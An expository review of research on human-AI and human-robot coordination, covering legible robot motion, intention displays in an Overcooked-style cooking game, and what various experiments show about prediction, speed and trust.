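# Human-AI teamwork: does knowing an AI partner's intentions speed coordination?

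## What it means to predict a partner, and why it might save time

In human-AI teamwork, at least one person and at least one artificial agent work towards a common goal, and each depends on what the other does. The agent may be a robot arm at a workbench, a character in a video game, a program that routes drones or a language model that edits files. People have to guess the agent's next move, as they would with a new colleague, but usually with less information. Designers have tried to help them by showing them the agent's goals, plans or decision rules. They hope that people who know what the agent is about to do will lose less time to waiting, collisions and duplicated effort.

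Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) argue in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that people do not need a theory of a machine's goals when they can predict it exactly. The paper compares an autopilot with a drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. Pilots trust the autopilot with their lives but treat it as part of the controls, setting a heading that the machine holds. The same pilots would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with the drone, because it chooses its own actions in situations that nobody could specify beforehand. When people cannot see what determines a machine's next action, they start to attribute goals and abilities to it, and cooperation has to rest on those guesses.

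A wrong guess about a partner does more harm when the task has high interdependence, the degree to which one partner's useful actions depend on what the other does. Two people carrying a wardrobe down a staircase gain a great deal from knowing each other's plans, while two people packing separate boxes at separate tables gain almost nothing.

### A kitchen for two cooks

Much of the research uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game about cooks in a cramped kitchen. Micah Carroll and colleagues published a research version in 2019, and other groups have since adapted its code. A person steers one cook with the keyboard, and a program steers the other. The kitchen is a small grid with dispensers for ingredients and dishes, a pot and a serving counter. Each cook carries one thing at a time, and two cooks cannot stand on the same square.

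For *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) built a variant of the game at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The pair has 50 seconds to complete as many recipes as it can from a list on the screen. To make a soup of two onions and a tomato, a lone cook takes three trips from a dispenser to the pot, then one to fetch a dish, one to fill it and one to the counter. Two cooks can share those trips, but Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari point out in *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* that the game demands coordination on tasks (who fetches what) and on movement (who goes where). If both cooks fetch the last tomato, one has wasted a trip. If they meet in a passage one square wide, neither gets through until one backs out.

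An intention is a goal or planned action that an agent holds before it acts. Le Guillou and colleagues adopt a three-level hierarchy proposed by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. In the kitchen, a distal (long-term) intention is to cook a particular soup, a proximal (immediate) intention is to fetch an onion now, and a motor intention is to make a single movement, such as a step to the left. A partner who knows only which soup the agent is making can fetch a missing ingredient but may still walk into the agent. Knowing only the agent's next step would let the partner dodge but give them no basis for dividing the work.

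A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in any situation it might meet. A programmer can write the rule, or the agent can learn it through practice. "Fetch a tomato whenever the pot holds two onions" is part of a policy, while "I am fetching a tomato" is an intention on one occasion. A world model is an agent's internal representation of its surroundings and how actions change them. For example, an agent can use one to predict that a full pot, once lit, will hold soup a few seconds later. Some agents have a policy but no world model, and two agents with identical world models may behave differently because they pursue different goals.

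People also form mental models of machines, which cover what a machine is for, how it works and what it will do next. When team members share such expectations about the task and each other, psychologists call this a shared mental model. Lyons and colleagues say it can include the equipment, the procedures, each member's skills, and the roles and dependencies between members. They report that human teams with shared mental models perform better, and that teams build these models by communicating.

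Situation awareness is narrower and changes from moment to moment. It is a person's grasp of what is happening (level 1), what it means (level 2) and what will happen next (level 3). For example, a player sees that the other cook is carrying a dish, understands that the cook is about to empty the pot, and expects the pot to be free in two seconds, so the player sets off for an onion. Predicting a partner is level 3 applied to that partner, and in this example it saves time because the player starts moving before the pot is free. Designers have also used a scheme of agent transparency based on these three levels in displays for people who supervise autonomous vehicles.

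### Acting before the partner has finished

The reasons for expecting prediction to save time come mostly from research on pairs of people. *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006) defines joint action as any social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their environment. It argues that success depends on the ability to share representations, to predict actions, and to combine the predicted effects of one's own actions with those of the other person's. *Prediction in Joint Action* (Sebanz and Knoblich, 2009) separates predictions about what the partner will do, when, and where. Two people changing a bed need to know whether the pillow or the blanket comes first, they need to lift the blanket at the same moment, and they do best to hold it at opposite ends. The margin for timing is often a few hundred milliseconds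 or less, so anyone who waits to see the other person lift before starting will be late.

Pesquita, Whitwell and Enns (2017), in *Predictive joint-action model*, describe how a mind might get around that delay. Their example is two young brothers carrying a table into a garden. Each boy's brain, in this account, runs a hierarchy of predictions with three layers:

- At the top sits the shared goal, carrying the table together, from which the brain derives an expected next state of the pair.
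- In the middle, paired models of oneself and of the partner turn that state into an expected movement for each boy. The half that concerns oneself issues the command to the muscles.
- At the bottom, the brain compares what the boy sees and feels with what it expected from each of them. The tug of the table on his hands mixes both brothers' forces, and the comparison helps to sort out whose force was whose.

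Mismatches travel back up and correct the layer above. The middle layer saves time because the command to the boy's own muscles already contains a forecast of his brother's step, so he can plan his own step before he sees or feels his brother's. Pesquita and colleagues offer the model as a broad framework for existing findings, and they say that a working computational version would need much finer detail at every level.

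People can predict what a partner will do by watching the partner move or by knowing the partner's task. Knowing the task can let them predict much further ahead. For example, a pedestrian who sees a red traffic light expects the cars to stop before any driver has touched the brake. An announced intention similarly gives people information they would otherwise have to infer from movement, and it can do so before the partner moves.

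An experiment by Günther Knoblich and Jerome Jordan, which Sebanz and colleagues describe, shows that a simple cue can help partners coordinate. Participants had to keep a circle on top of a dot that moved across a screen and turned abruptly at the edges. The best tactic was to brake before the turn. People working alone used one button to accelerate and another to slow down, while in pairs each person controlled one button. Pairs gradually learned to anticipate each other, but they matched the performance of individuals only when every press sounded a tone, which let each partner hear when the other had acted but conveyed no explanation or plan.

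### Thirty milliseconds from a steady finger

Glover and Dixon measured the time saved directly in *The Role of Predictability in Cooperative and Competitive Joint Action* (2017). Two people sat facing each other across a keyboard. After a tone, the first player pressed a key whenever he or she liked, and the second player had to press another key as soon as possible afterwards. In the cooperative version, both players wanted the second to be fast, while in the competitive version, the first tried to slow the second down. Neither player could talk or move anything except one finger, so the first player could help or hinder the second only through the timing of a single press.

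Across the 32 pairs in the analysis, the first player's timing varied much less in cooperation than in competition, with standard deviations of 312 and 2,575 milliseconds. The second player also took about a seventh less time to respond to the first player's press in cooperation, averaging 199 milliseconds compared with 232 in competition.

Glover and Dixon then asked whether predictability itself produced the difference. They estimated the probability *p* that the first player, having not yet pressed, would press in the next millisecond, and expressed it as information, −log₂ *p*. Higher values mean a more surprising press. The mean was 7.92 bits in cooperation and 10.72 in competition, or roughly a 1 in 240 chance per millisecond against 1 in 1,700. Responses were slower when the press was more surprising. Once their statistical model included this measure, adding whether the pair was cooperating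 or competing did not improve it.

In a second experiment, 64 students sat alone in front of a drawing of a finger, which pressed an on-screen button at the times the first players had produced. The students took 310 milliseconds on average with the cooperative timings and 346 with the competitive ones. The gap was nearly the same as before, so glances and other hidden signals cannot account for it. This experiment is more useful than the first for designing an artificial partner, because the students were responding to a machine that reproduced only the timing of a person's presses.

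The cooperative players helped by pressing at a moment the other person could prepare for, not by pressing quickly. They waited 1,134 milliseconds on average before pressing, far longer than a simple key press requires.

People seem to make themselves predictable deliberately when they have little other information about what their partner is doing. In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), Cordula Vesper and colleagues reported that people timed their key presses more consistently when coordinating with a partner than when alone, and that steadier timing went with better coordination. In a follow-up, *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (2013), Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues had 24 students, in pairs, steer cursors towards a target and try to arrive together. When a screen hid the partner and the partner's display, participants moved faster and more uniformly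 than when they could see both, and the pairs were equally well synchronised. The researchers then shuffled the recorded trials, matching each person's movement with one their partner had made in a different trial. This reduced synchrony more for trials in which the partner had been visible. People who could see each other had been adjusting to their partner's particular movement, while those who could not had relied on moving regularly. An AI agent can support coordination by behaving steadily or by letting its partner see what it is doing.

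Two results limit this argument. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* (2020) reports that people synchronised worse with a partner whose movements varied a great deal than with a steady one, even in an experiment that made the variable movements completely predictable. Knowing what a partner will do does not help much if one cannot physically keep up. Putra and Kano (2026), in *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, tracked the eyes of 70 people, in 64 pairings, who took turns hitting a ball against a wall. They counted a pair as well coordinated if it did better together than the average of its members' solo scores. The best indicator of success was how well players anticipated the outcome of their own shots, ahead of physical similarity, social closeness and synchrony in heart rate. Partners whose predictions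 about their own shots were alike also coordinated better, perhaps because each behaved as the other implicitly expected. This is a correlation in one game, but it suggests that some of what looks like reading a partner is two people having similar expectations, which a person and a program may not share at first.

People may also model a machine partner's task less readily than a human partner's. When two people sit side by side and each responds to a different colour, each is slowed by cues that point towards the other's response, as if both tasks were their own. Sebanz and Knoblich mention unpublished data in which this interference disappeared once a machine controlled the other person's actions. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a 2017 review, likewise concludes that prediction works differently with machine partners. Unpublished data from before 2009 are weak evidence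 about present-day agents, which behave far more like people than a machine-driven key press did. If the effect holds, though, a display would have to supply what people normally work out unprompted about a human partner.

### Observable, predictable, directable

Engineers designing machines to work with people reached a similar list of needs. In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues published ten challenges for making automation a "team player", including the need for partners to predict each other, direct each other, and make their status and intentions clear. In 2014 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues reduced these needs to three requirements for agents that work with people, as part of a method they named coactive design. Observability means an agent makes its status, intentions and knowledge visible to others. Predictability means others can foresee its actions well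 enough to rely on them when planning their own. Directability means the agent can take direction from others and give it.

An agent can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A delivery robot that follows the same corridor at the same hour every day is predictable even without a display. A cook in *Overcooked* that picked its next ingredient at random and announced each choice would be observable, but its partner could not plan beyond the current announcement. A person who foresees that an agent is about to ruin the soup gains little from knowing this unless they can stop it. Observability does not always require a screen. Engineers can shape a robot arm's path so that the movement reveals its goal early, a property they call legibility.

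Transparency is the broad term for displaying an agent's current state, intentions, reasons or expected outcomes. An explanation gives the reasons for the agent's actions. "I am going to the tomato dispenser" is an intention, and "because the pot still lacks a tomato" is an explanation. Partners need to know the agent's intention to keep out of its way, but they need an explanation when they suspect a mistake.

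### Four things that "better teamwork" can mean

Researchers who report that a display improved teamwork may have measured any of four outcomes, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

Accuracy is the most direct measure of prediction. An experimenter can pause the game, ask the player what the agent will do next, and count the correct answers. Speed can be measured as the time the team takes to finish a task, or as coordination time, which runs from the start of the partner's action until the person correctly infers its goal or begins the matching action. A person can predict perfectly and still be slow if the correct prediction comes too late to use.

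The quality of the result is what the team achieves, such as soups served, targets found or errors avoided. It doesn't always improve with speed, since a pair may finish sooner but make more mistakes. The last outcome is what people feel, above all their trust in the agent and their sense that the collaboration runs fluently. Le Guillou and colleagues took the score from the game and measured feelings with a 23-statement questionnaire. Such ratings matter because people stop using machines they distrust, but they can't replace measurements of speed. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment with a program that proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see why the program proposed a change, they complied twice as often, and their trust in it no longer correlated with how often they complied.

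### When a display is worth reading

The 33-millisecond gain in the button experiment required no extra reading by the second player. A display, however, takes time to read and can be wrong. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these drawbacks weigh against the benefit.

A person and an agent must each take one of two routes through a kitchen, and they collide if they choose the same one. The person knows from experience that the agent takes its more likely route with probability *p*, which is at least one half. A collision causes a delay of *c* seconds. Without a display, the person has two sensible options. One is to take the agent's less likely route, which leads to a collision with probability 1 − *p* and so to an average delay of (1 − *p*)*c* seconds. The other is to wait until the agent has committed to a route, which takes *w* seconds and avoids the collision.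 With the better option, the average delay is the smaller of (1 − *p*)*c* and *w*.

Now add a display of the agent's intended route. Reading it costs *r* seconds, and it is right with probability *q*. A person who follows it pays *r* every time and collides with probability 1 − *q*. The average saving is therefore

min(*w*, (1 − *p*)*c*) − *r* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

Let a collision cost 4 seconds, waiting 3 seconds and reading half a second.

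| Agent takes its likelier route (*p*) | Display is right (*q*) | Cost without display | Cost with display | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| 90% | 100% | 0.4 s | 0.5 s | −0.1 s |
| 50% | 80% | 2.0 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 90% | 80% | 0.4 s | 1.3 s | −0.9 s |

A perfect display wastes time if the person could already guess the agent's route nine times out of ten, but a display that is wrong one time in five is still well worth reading if the person has no idea which route the agent will take. With these numbers, waiting is never the better option, so the formula simplifies to (*q* − *p*)*c* − *r*. The display saves time only if it is more accurate than the person's own guess by more than *r*/*c*, which is 12.5 percentage points here. If waiting took only 0.4 seconds, however, letting the agent go first would be faster than reading even a perfect display.

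The person's own accuracy also changes with practice. Someone who meets an agent for the first time may be close to *p* = 50%. After dozens of rounds with the same agent, they may have learned its habits well enough to exceed 87.5%, the point in this example beyond which even a perfect display saves less time than the half second it takes to read. A five-minute experiment and an hour-long one can therefore produce different results for the same display.

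## A tea-making robot whose movements reveal its goal

A robot arm has to move to fetch a cup, so a partner who can tell from the movement which cup it is heading for doesn't need to read a display. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured how much time this saves.

The task imitated a coffee shop. For each tea order, a two-armed robot fetched a coloured cup and a person gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour. Nobody told the person which colour came next, so they had to work it out from the arm's movement. Both partners put their items on a tray before starting the next order. In each round of four orders, the robot took the two front cups first and then the two back cups, so the person had to guess the colour on the first and third orders but knew it on the second and fourth.

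Eighteen people, five of them with a technical background, practised once and then played three rounds. The robot moved differently in each round, and the order of the movement styles varied from person to person. The researchers told participants only that they were testing three "programs".

### Three ways to reach for a cup

Functional motion reaches the goal without collisions. The robot planned it with a standard method that tries random arm positions and links them into a branching tree until one branch reaches the cup. Even after the path is smoothed, the arm may twist and swing towards the wrong cup on its way to the right one.

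Predictable motion matches what a partner who knows the goal would expect, which is usually a direct reach. Legible motion lets a partner who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Roboticists had often treated legibility as a by-product of predictability until Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, pointed out that predictability depends on inferring the movement from the goal, while legibility depends on inferring the goal from the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare predictable motion to the everyday handwriting people use in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use when someone else has to read the page.

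If two cups stand far apart, a direct reach is legible as well as predictable, because it could be heading for only one of them. If they stand side by side, a direct reach could be heading for either cup for most of the way, so a legible reach for the right-hand cup swings out to the right at the start.

### The observer's guess as a formula

To plan either kind of movement, the robot needs a model of what people expect. Dragan and her co-authors assumed that people expect efficiency, and they gave every path ξ a cost:

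*C*[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(*t*)|² d*t*

Here ξ(*t*) is the arm's configuration at time *t*, and ξ′(*t*) is its velocity. For a movement of fixed duration, the lowest-cost path is a straight line at constant speed. The predictable planner searches for the lowest-cost path, with a penalty for coming close to obstacles.

The legible planner also models a person who has watched the arm go from its start *S* to its present position *Q*. This observer gives each possible goal *G* the probability

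*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) = (1/*Z*) · exp(−*C*[*S*→*Q*] − *V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*S*)) · *P*(*G*).

*V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*Q*) is the lowest cost at which the arm could still get from *Q* to *G*, and *V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*S*) is the lowest cost from the start. *P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the best route to *G* that includes the movement so far with the best route overall, so a goal loses probability if the arm has taken an inefficient path toward it. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if people expect a path's probability to fall exponentially with its cost, and if the lowest-cost continuation can approximate all possible ones.

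Suppose that two cups are equally likely and equally far from the start. *P*(*G*) and *V*<sub>*G*</sub>(*S*) are then the same for both and cancel out. The cost of the movement so far always cancels, which leaves only the remaining costs. Let these be 3.0 to the true goal and 3.4 to the other cup, partway along a direct reach. The observer gives the true goal a probability of

e<sup>−3.0</sup> / (e<sup>−3.0</sup> + e<sup>−3.4</sup>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.4</sup>) ≈ 60%.

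If an exaggerated path makes the remaining costs 3.0 and 4.5, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.5</sup>), or about 82%.

Legible motion maximises a weighted average of this probability for the robot's real goal *G*<sub>*R*</sub> over the whole movement:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ *P*(*G*<sub>*R*</sub> | *S*→ξ(*t*)) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger early on because any path eventually reveals its goal. For a movement that lasts *T* seconds, it can be *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*. If the observer's guess is checked at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds of a four-second movement, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A direct reach that yields 50%, 60%, 75% and 95% then scores 0.63. An exaggerated reach that yields 50%, 82%, 92% and 98% scores 0.73, and most of its advantage comes from the guess at one second.

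The planner starts from the direct path and bends it step by step in whatever direction raises the score, so the robot exaggerates its movements without being programmed to. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that in some layouts the score keeps rising as the path swings further out. Because the cost of the movement so far cancels, the modelled observer never treats a bizarre detour as a sign that something is wrong. Real people start to suspect that the robot has broken down or has a different goal, so the planner needs a cap on *C*.

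### A third less time to guess the cup

Coordination time ended when the person named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. On the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with legible motion. Functional motion was by far the slowest. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well.

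This gain was much smaller in total task time, which ran until the last ingredient touched the tray. People finished clearly faster with predictable motion than with functional motion, but the further improvement from legible motion was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Still, 15 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. If the two motions were equally fast, a result at least that strong in legible motion's favour would occur less than once in 200 tries, so a small improvement seems more likely than none. The video recordings show that some people guessed the cup sooner but then glanced back at the robot while gathering ingredients to check their guess, which explains part of the lost gain.

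Dragan and colleagues also timed how long both partners moved at once, because they expected people to hold back from an erratic arm. But people worked alongside it quite happily, and the robot took longer over its part than they did over theirs, so this measure equalled the person's gathering time and added no information. The robot's slowness also affects how to interpret the total task time, because an order is complete only when the cup is on the tray as well. If the robot finishes last, a head start for the person doesn't complete the order any sooner.

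When asked at the end which program was fastest, easiest and preferred, participants scored legible motion higher than predictable motion, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall. The two differed less in ratings of fluency, trust and safety. Functional motion came last on every scale, while the differences between the other two were not significant. Several people read motives into the functional motion's random detours. One said the robot "tricked me", and others thought it was searching.

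Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more expected than the predictable one, although the planner had deliberately bent it away from the direct path. Some called the direct reach inefficient. The researchers suspected that people who find a movement easy to work with persuade themselves afterwards that they had expected it. To test this, they showed videos to 16 other people online, who did not have to guess the cup and only chose the movement that better matched what they had imagined. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time, which fits this explanation.

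An earlier experiment weakens this explanation. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people online videos of a moving dot, a human arm or a two-armed robot. People found the direct reach more expected for the dot and the human, but not for the robot, even though they knew its goal. The researchers asked five other people what they would expect of the robot, and each gave a different answer. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought its big hand would have to steer around the neighbouring object. So people may never have expected a direct reach from such a machine, whether or not they knew its goal.

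### What the design favoured

Several choices in the tea experiment made differences between the motions easier to see. For example, all movements took the same amount of time. A fair test of the path's shape required this, since people might otherwise have guessed the goal sooner just because the arm moved faster. But a legible path is longer than a direct one, so a robot already working at its top speed would need extra time to follow it, which the experiment did not account for.

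The researchers chose the functional motion by generating a small set of paths and picking the one with the lowest legibility score. The large gap between functional and predictable motion therefore comes from comparing an unusually misleading reach with a direct one. An average path from the same planner would probably have done better.

The third order was deliberately ambiguous, with the cups further from the robot and closer together. The comparison between legible and predictable motion is sound for such cases, but the first order shows that legible motion has no benefit when the cups are easy to tell apart. Each person also saw the ambiguous order only once per type of motion, so the result is weak evidence of how someone would respond after watching the same arm for a week. No condition had the robot say the cup's colour aloud, which might have saved more time than any path, since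 the four cups were different colours.

### Where the formula stops working

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten ways of scoring legibility with what people could infer. They showed 640 people videos of a robot arm, stopped after a quarter, half and three quarters of the movement, and asked which object it was going for. The scores correlated with the share of correct guesses at only around 0.5. In a second test, 102 people saw simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how well people guessed, but Dragan's formula does not include the observer's position, and it wrongly scored a straight path as the more legible. That test used only two movements, and neither test measured how quickly people responded.

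The formula can also lead a robot to signal an intention that doesn't help the other person. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can already see which end it is heading for, but needs to know on which side it will pass. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth past an oncoming robot in a corridor two metres wide. They calculated from the recorded paths when the person and robot were safely on course to miss each other. This was 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before their closest approach when the robot signalled its passing side, 0.3 seconds before when it signalled nothing, and 0.1 seconds before when it made its destination legible.

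A second group of 45 people walked while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They too settled on a passing side earlier when the robot signalled one, 1.8 to 2.4 seconds ahead compared with 0.8. Better prediction cannot explain all of this, because the signalling robots also did more of the swerving. People in the first group gave all the robots similar ratings when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going.

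### A partner who waits for the robot

*Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018) tested a robot that combined legible motion with the ability to recognise which cup its partner was reaching for. The person and the robot each took a cup and emptied it into one of two bins. The robot chose the bin, and the person had to use the same one. Eighteen students tried all four combinations of legible or predictable motion with early or late recognition.

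Legible motion had only a marginally significant effect on how soon people first moved towards a bin (p < 0.09), and recognizing the bin early did not significantly improve the performance measures. Participants still rated fluency and the robot's contribution higher when the motion was legible. Many of them held their cup back to pour at the same moment as the robot rather than trying to be quick, so knowing the bin early saved them no time.

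### Drawing the path before the arm moves

A designer can show people a robot's planned path in advance without changing how it moves. In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) used a headset that draws graphics over the wearer's view of the room. The wearer saw a row of ghostly blue arms along the route the real arm was going to take. Thirty-two people judged whether the arm would hit blocks on a table in each of 14 planned movements. They did this with the headset, with a three-dimensional model on a computer screen, and by watching the arm move with a stop button in hand.

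| | Correct judgements | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 11.95 s |
| Computer screen | 66% | 19.39 s |
| Watching the arm | 60% | not comparable |

The headset cut the time by 38% compared with the screen. The conference version, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), reported a 62% reduction, dividing the same 7.4-second difference by the shorter time instead of the longer one. People were not significantly more accurate with the screen than when watching the arm with no display, so showing the plan does not help much if people struggle to relate it to the room.

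People studied the robot arm's path and made judgments while the arm stood still, so the task did not test joint work. Twelve seconds is a long time to read a display. That wait could be worthwhile before a movement that might break something, but is probably too long for routine tea-making.

Two studies of delivery robots did measure how long joint work took. In *ARROCH* (2021), people did jigsaw puzzles and got up to open doors for the robots. When people could see the robots' plans in augmented reality, both they and the robots finished their own tasks sooner. Team completion time, measured by when the slowest member finished, also fell. The comparison group saw the robots' planned actions too, but on an ordinary screen, so the gain came from the form of the display and whatever else the new interface offered, not from knowing the plans. The earlier study it built on, *Negotiation-based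 Human-Robot Collaboration via Augmented Reality* (2019), also found shorter completion times with augmented reality than with a flat display.

A phone can show similar information without a headset. According to NYU Tandon's announcement *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* (2026), 58 people viewed scenes in which an app drew a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone over the camera picture. They correctly answered 86.5% of questions about the robot's goal, obstacles and safe places to stand. People could therefore read the display, but how much it helped them is unclear, because the announcement gives no score for people without the app and no measure of speed.

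### An arm that shows what it has understood

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a program infers which object they want and adds its own steering. Engineers develop such systems mainly for people with motor impairments. Users cannot see which object the program has inferred, so they keep steering even when they could let go. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the arm's movement reveal that object. The program compares many directions at every instant and favours those that a person heading for the inferred object would be much more likely to choose than a person heading for any other object. It balances this against progress towards the inferred object.

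In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through, the program paused and asked them which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54% of trials, close to chance. They were right in 96% and 99% of trials with two levels of assistance designed to make the inferred target legible. The stronger level did not further improve ratings of collaboration, and some participants found it too assertive.

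Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. They pushed the joystick 27% less hard on average when the assistance was legible, but the task took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91) because the arm had a fixed speed limit and a longer path to follow. The tea experiment could not show this delay because its movements had equal durations. Because the trials took longer, total effort fell by only about 18%. That may still be worth an extra second for someone who tires quickly. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the program is confident but wrong. A legible movement should expose the mistake sooner, but the program also takes more control when it is confident, so the user may find the mistake harder to correct.

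## A cooking game in which the AI announces its intentions

A robot arm can curve its path to show which cup it is reaching for, but a cook in *Overcooked* moves one square at a time, and a single step can fit several plans. Marin Le Guillou, Marine Pagliari, Laurent Prévot and Bruno Berberian therefore displayed the AI cook's intentions on the screen. In each of their three experiments for ONERA, published in 2023, half of the participants saw these intentions and the other half played the same game without them.

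The display showed the AI's intentions at all three of Pacherie's levels at once (the recipe, the next step and the next movement) but gave no reasons for them. Le Guillou and colleagues argue that people who must act within seconds rely on rules of thumb about their partner. They also argue that designers may find it easier to extract a program's intentions than the causes of its actions.

The agent used a basic planning algorithm, adapted from one by Carroll and his co-authors, and had not learned to cook through practice. The game advanced ten times a second, which set the agent's pace.

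### More trust, but no more soup

In the first experiment, 60 people aged 20 to 35 played three practice games and then 50 games in five blocks of ten. Every block used the same kitchens, but the researchers rotated or flipped them to keep people from memorising the layouts. Scores rose from block to block, but the display made no detectable difference to scores (F = 0.815, p = 0.370). F compares the gap between the groups with the ordinary spread between people, and a value below 1 means the gap is no larger than expected from chance.

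People who had seen the intentions trusted the agent more (p = 0.028) and credited it with a larger share of the team's work (p = 0.019). They also tended to find the collaboration more fluent (p = 0.056). These effects are modest. The test statistic for trust implies that a random person who saw the intentions would report more trust than one who didn't about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would put the trust result nearer 0.06. But the second experiment also found higher trust, so the effect on trust is probably real.

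The published accounts differ on when people gave these ratings. Le Guillou and colleagues write that people gave them once, after the last block, while Berberian and colleagues write that people gave them after every block. If Le Guillou and colleagues are right, people had known their partner for most of an hour when they rated it.

The display had a weaker effect on the agent's actual contribution than on people's impression of it. The researchers measured the actual contribution as the agent's share of actions that move a recipe forward, such as picking up an ingredient, starting the pot or serving a soup.

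### Fewer key presses

People with the display also pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046) but performed about as many useful actions as the other group, so the presses they saved must have been mostly for moving around. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret this as more efficient behaviour and a greater willingness to adapt to the agent. Knowing where the agent is going should indeed help people avoid some detours.

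But people also stop pressing keys while they read a display or wait for the agent to do what it has announced. Le Guillou and colleagues doubt that people were just waiting, because the agent's actual share of the work would then have risen more, but this does not rule out time spent reading. Taking fewer steps for the same output would benefit a warehouse worker who walks all day, but the game gave points only for soups. If the display had saved people time and they had used it well, the score should have gone up. The key-press result came from an exploratory analysis and only just reached significance, so on its own it is weak evidence of better coordination.

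The experiment did not measure coordination time or pause the game to ask players what the agent would do next, so it cannot show whether the display helped them predict the agent. Players may have ignored the display, learned the agent's habits without it, or spent as much time reading it as it saved them, any of which would leave the score unchanged.

### Passing ingredients to a weak cook

In the second experiment, players could hand items to the agent. As before, the participants (34 women and 34 men) played either with or without the display. Players with the display spent a larger share of their actions passing items (p = 0.003) and trusted the agent more (p = 0.047), but their teams scored significantly worse. The display increased trust even though the agent was equally good at cooking in both groups.

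Berberian and colleagues think the agent's poor cooking is highly likely to be why the display did not help. They think people who knew the agent's plans handed it more of the work, and it wasted their help. Correlations in the first experiment fit this explanation, as teams scored higher when the person did more and lower when the person credited the agent with a larger share of the work.

These correlations would also appear with a competent agent, though. Suppose the agent always does the work of 10 soups. If a player adds 10, the total is 20 and the agent has done half of the work. If a faster player adds 20, the total is 30 and the agent has done only a third. The score rises as the agent's share falls, although the agent cooked equally well with both players. The score also correlated very strongly (r = 0.90) with the number of useful actions, but every soup requires a fixed set of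 those actions, so this correlation is little evidence of who should perform them.

A better test is to change the agent or the display. Le Guillou did both in later experiments for a doctoral thesis, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023). When the agent cooked better, the display had less effect on behaviour and ratings. Perhaps people work readily with a capable cook whether or not it announces its plans. The thesis abstract does not mention any gain in score from the display, so the display does not seem to have raised scores even with a better agent.

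In another of these experiments, people saw only the agent's next step or only its next movement. They still cooperated more than people without a display, but they did not trust the agent more, and their scores were no lower. This fits poorly with the weak-cook explanation, because helping a bad cook should lower scores whatever people's reason for helping. Reading three kinds of information at once may have caused part of the loss in score.

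Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, later tried announcements from a stronger, learned agent. It has a "manager", which picks a subtask such as putting an onion in the pot, and "workers", which carry it out. In pilot tests, a constant stream of the manager's choices overwhelmed people, so the final version announced a subtask only when it mattered for coordination, for example when the person stood in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between messages.

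The 38 participants averaged 114 points with announcements and 125 without. The difference was not significant (p = 0.136), and the sample was too small to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. People who heard the announcements improved by 11.2 points per session, compared with 5.4 for those without them, but this difference could also be due to chance. Several people who got written messages did not notice them until the later sessions. The manager also sometimes switched subtasks halfway through, which made its last announcement wrong.

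*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) cites a similar result from human-robot research. In an experiment by Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, people trusted a robot more and thought better of the collaboration when the robot shared its intentions, but task performance did not improve significantly.

### Feeling in control

The third ONERA experiment measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) had proposed that research on this feeling in joint action could help determine what an AI should explain to its partner. A hundred people played 16 games each and rated after each one how much control they had felt and how responsible they felt for the outcome. In half of the games, both cooks could reach all the ingredients. In the other half, some ingredients were within reach of the person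 but not the agent, so the agent could not finish the recipes alone.

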